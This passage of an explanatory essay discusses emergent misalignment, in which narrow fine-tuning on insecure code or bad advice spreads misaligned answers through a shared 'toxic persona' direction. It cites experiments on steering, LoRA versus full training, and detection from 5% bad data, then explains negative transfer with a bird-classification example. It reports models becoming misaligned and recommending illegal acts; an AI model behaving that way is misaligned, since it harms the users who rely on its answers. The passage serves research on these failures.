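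Nadaf's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The persona directions in that experiment came from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf gave the model identical answers with a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The directions for four domains, including code, overlapped far more than chance would predict. Adding them to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

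These findings are compatible if a direction computed from one fine-tuned model mixes a shared part with a part specific to its dataset, as the truth probes did. The persona could also depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to adopt one in contexts that resemble its training, which would explain the effects of both distance and the Python prompt. But most detailed tests for a shared persona in open models involve only a few Qwen and Llama models.

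### Worse for robustness, better for interpretability

Emergent misalignment is evidence against a broad version of the robustness claim, because a representation that applied in many domains spread damage from one domain to others. However, it resulted from further training that changed the model, while the tests with blurred or altered photographs changed only the model's inputs. A shared concept could therefore help a model cope with new inputs and still make it more vulnerable to bad training data.

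Drake and Eberstadt come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on to the network, moved the activations towards the persona direction and made 3.4% of answers misaligned. Training all the weights moved the activations away from that direction, and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. They suggest that the limited add-on had to use the persona as a shortcut, while the full network had room to learn the narrow task separately. But misalignment still spread from bad medical advice when all the weights were trained, so extra capacity is not a reliable defence.

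The sharing helped interpretability. If the damage had consisted of thousands of unrelated changes, Wang and colleagues could hardly have traced it to ten features or noticed it when only 5% of the data were bad.

People can still predict only part of the model's behaviour from the name "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its factual accuracy, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

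### When the same concept means opposite things

Sharing can also cause errors when nothing in the training data is wrong. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) describes negative transfer as the case in which knowledge from one domain, the source, makes a model worse in another, the target. *Continuous Transfer Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment* (2020) writes this as

target error after training on source and target > target error after training on the target alone

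Suppose a model must tell young birds from adults using a single concept, "spotted breast". Young American robins have spotted breasts and adults don't. In spotted sandpipers it is the breeding adults that have the spots. Assume that the detector is perfect, that half the birds of each species are spotted, and that the pattern holds for 90% of birds:

| Species | Young, if spotted | Young, if plain |
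|---|---|---|
| American robin | 90% | 10% |
| Spotted sandpiper | 10% | 90% |

Suppose we now train the model on 800 robins and 200 sandpipers together. Of the 500 spotted birds, 370 (74%) are young, made up of 360 robins and 10 sandpipers, so the model learns that spots mean a young bird. It classifies 90% of robins correctly but only 10% of sandpipers. A model trained only on the 200 sandpipers would have classified 90% of them correctly, so adding the robins raised the error on sandpipers from 10% to 90%. With equal numbers of each species, the two patterns would cancel out and the concept would not predict age.

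In this example, the model recognizes the concept equally well in both domains, but the concept's relation to the label does not transfer, so a test of concept accuracy would not reveal the problem. "Spotted breast" has the same score and meaning in both domains, so context-specific encoding is not the cause.

Fitting the source domain more closely can increase a model's errors on the target domain, which *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) describes as negative transfer. For example, a model that ignored the spots would get half the sandpipers right, while one that had mastered robins would get only a tenth right.

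Methods that force domains to share a representation run the same risk. If each archive covers one species, training that penalises activations for revealing which archive a photograph came from also removes the information the model needs to interpret the spots. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) tested eight transfer methods on four benchmarks to find out when such harm occurs. It also proposed a way to reduce the harm, which improved all six deep-learning methods it was added to.

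Adding "sandpiper" to the list of concepts would not be enough for a bottleneck model whose second stage is a single linear layer. That layer has one weight connecting "spotted breast" to "young", which can't be both positive for robins and negative for sandpipers. The model needs a combined concept, such as "spotted sandpiper", or a separate second stage for each species.

The faulty model is still easy to understand. Anyone who knows sandpipers could see the positive weight on "spotted breast" and predict which birds the model will get wrong.
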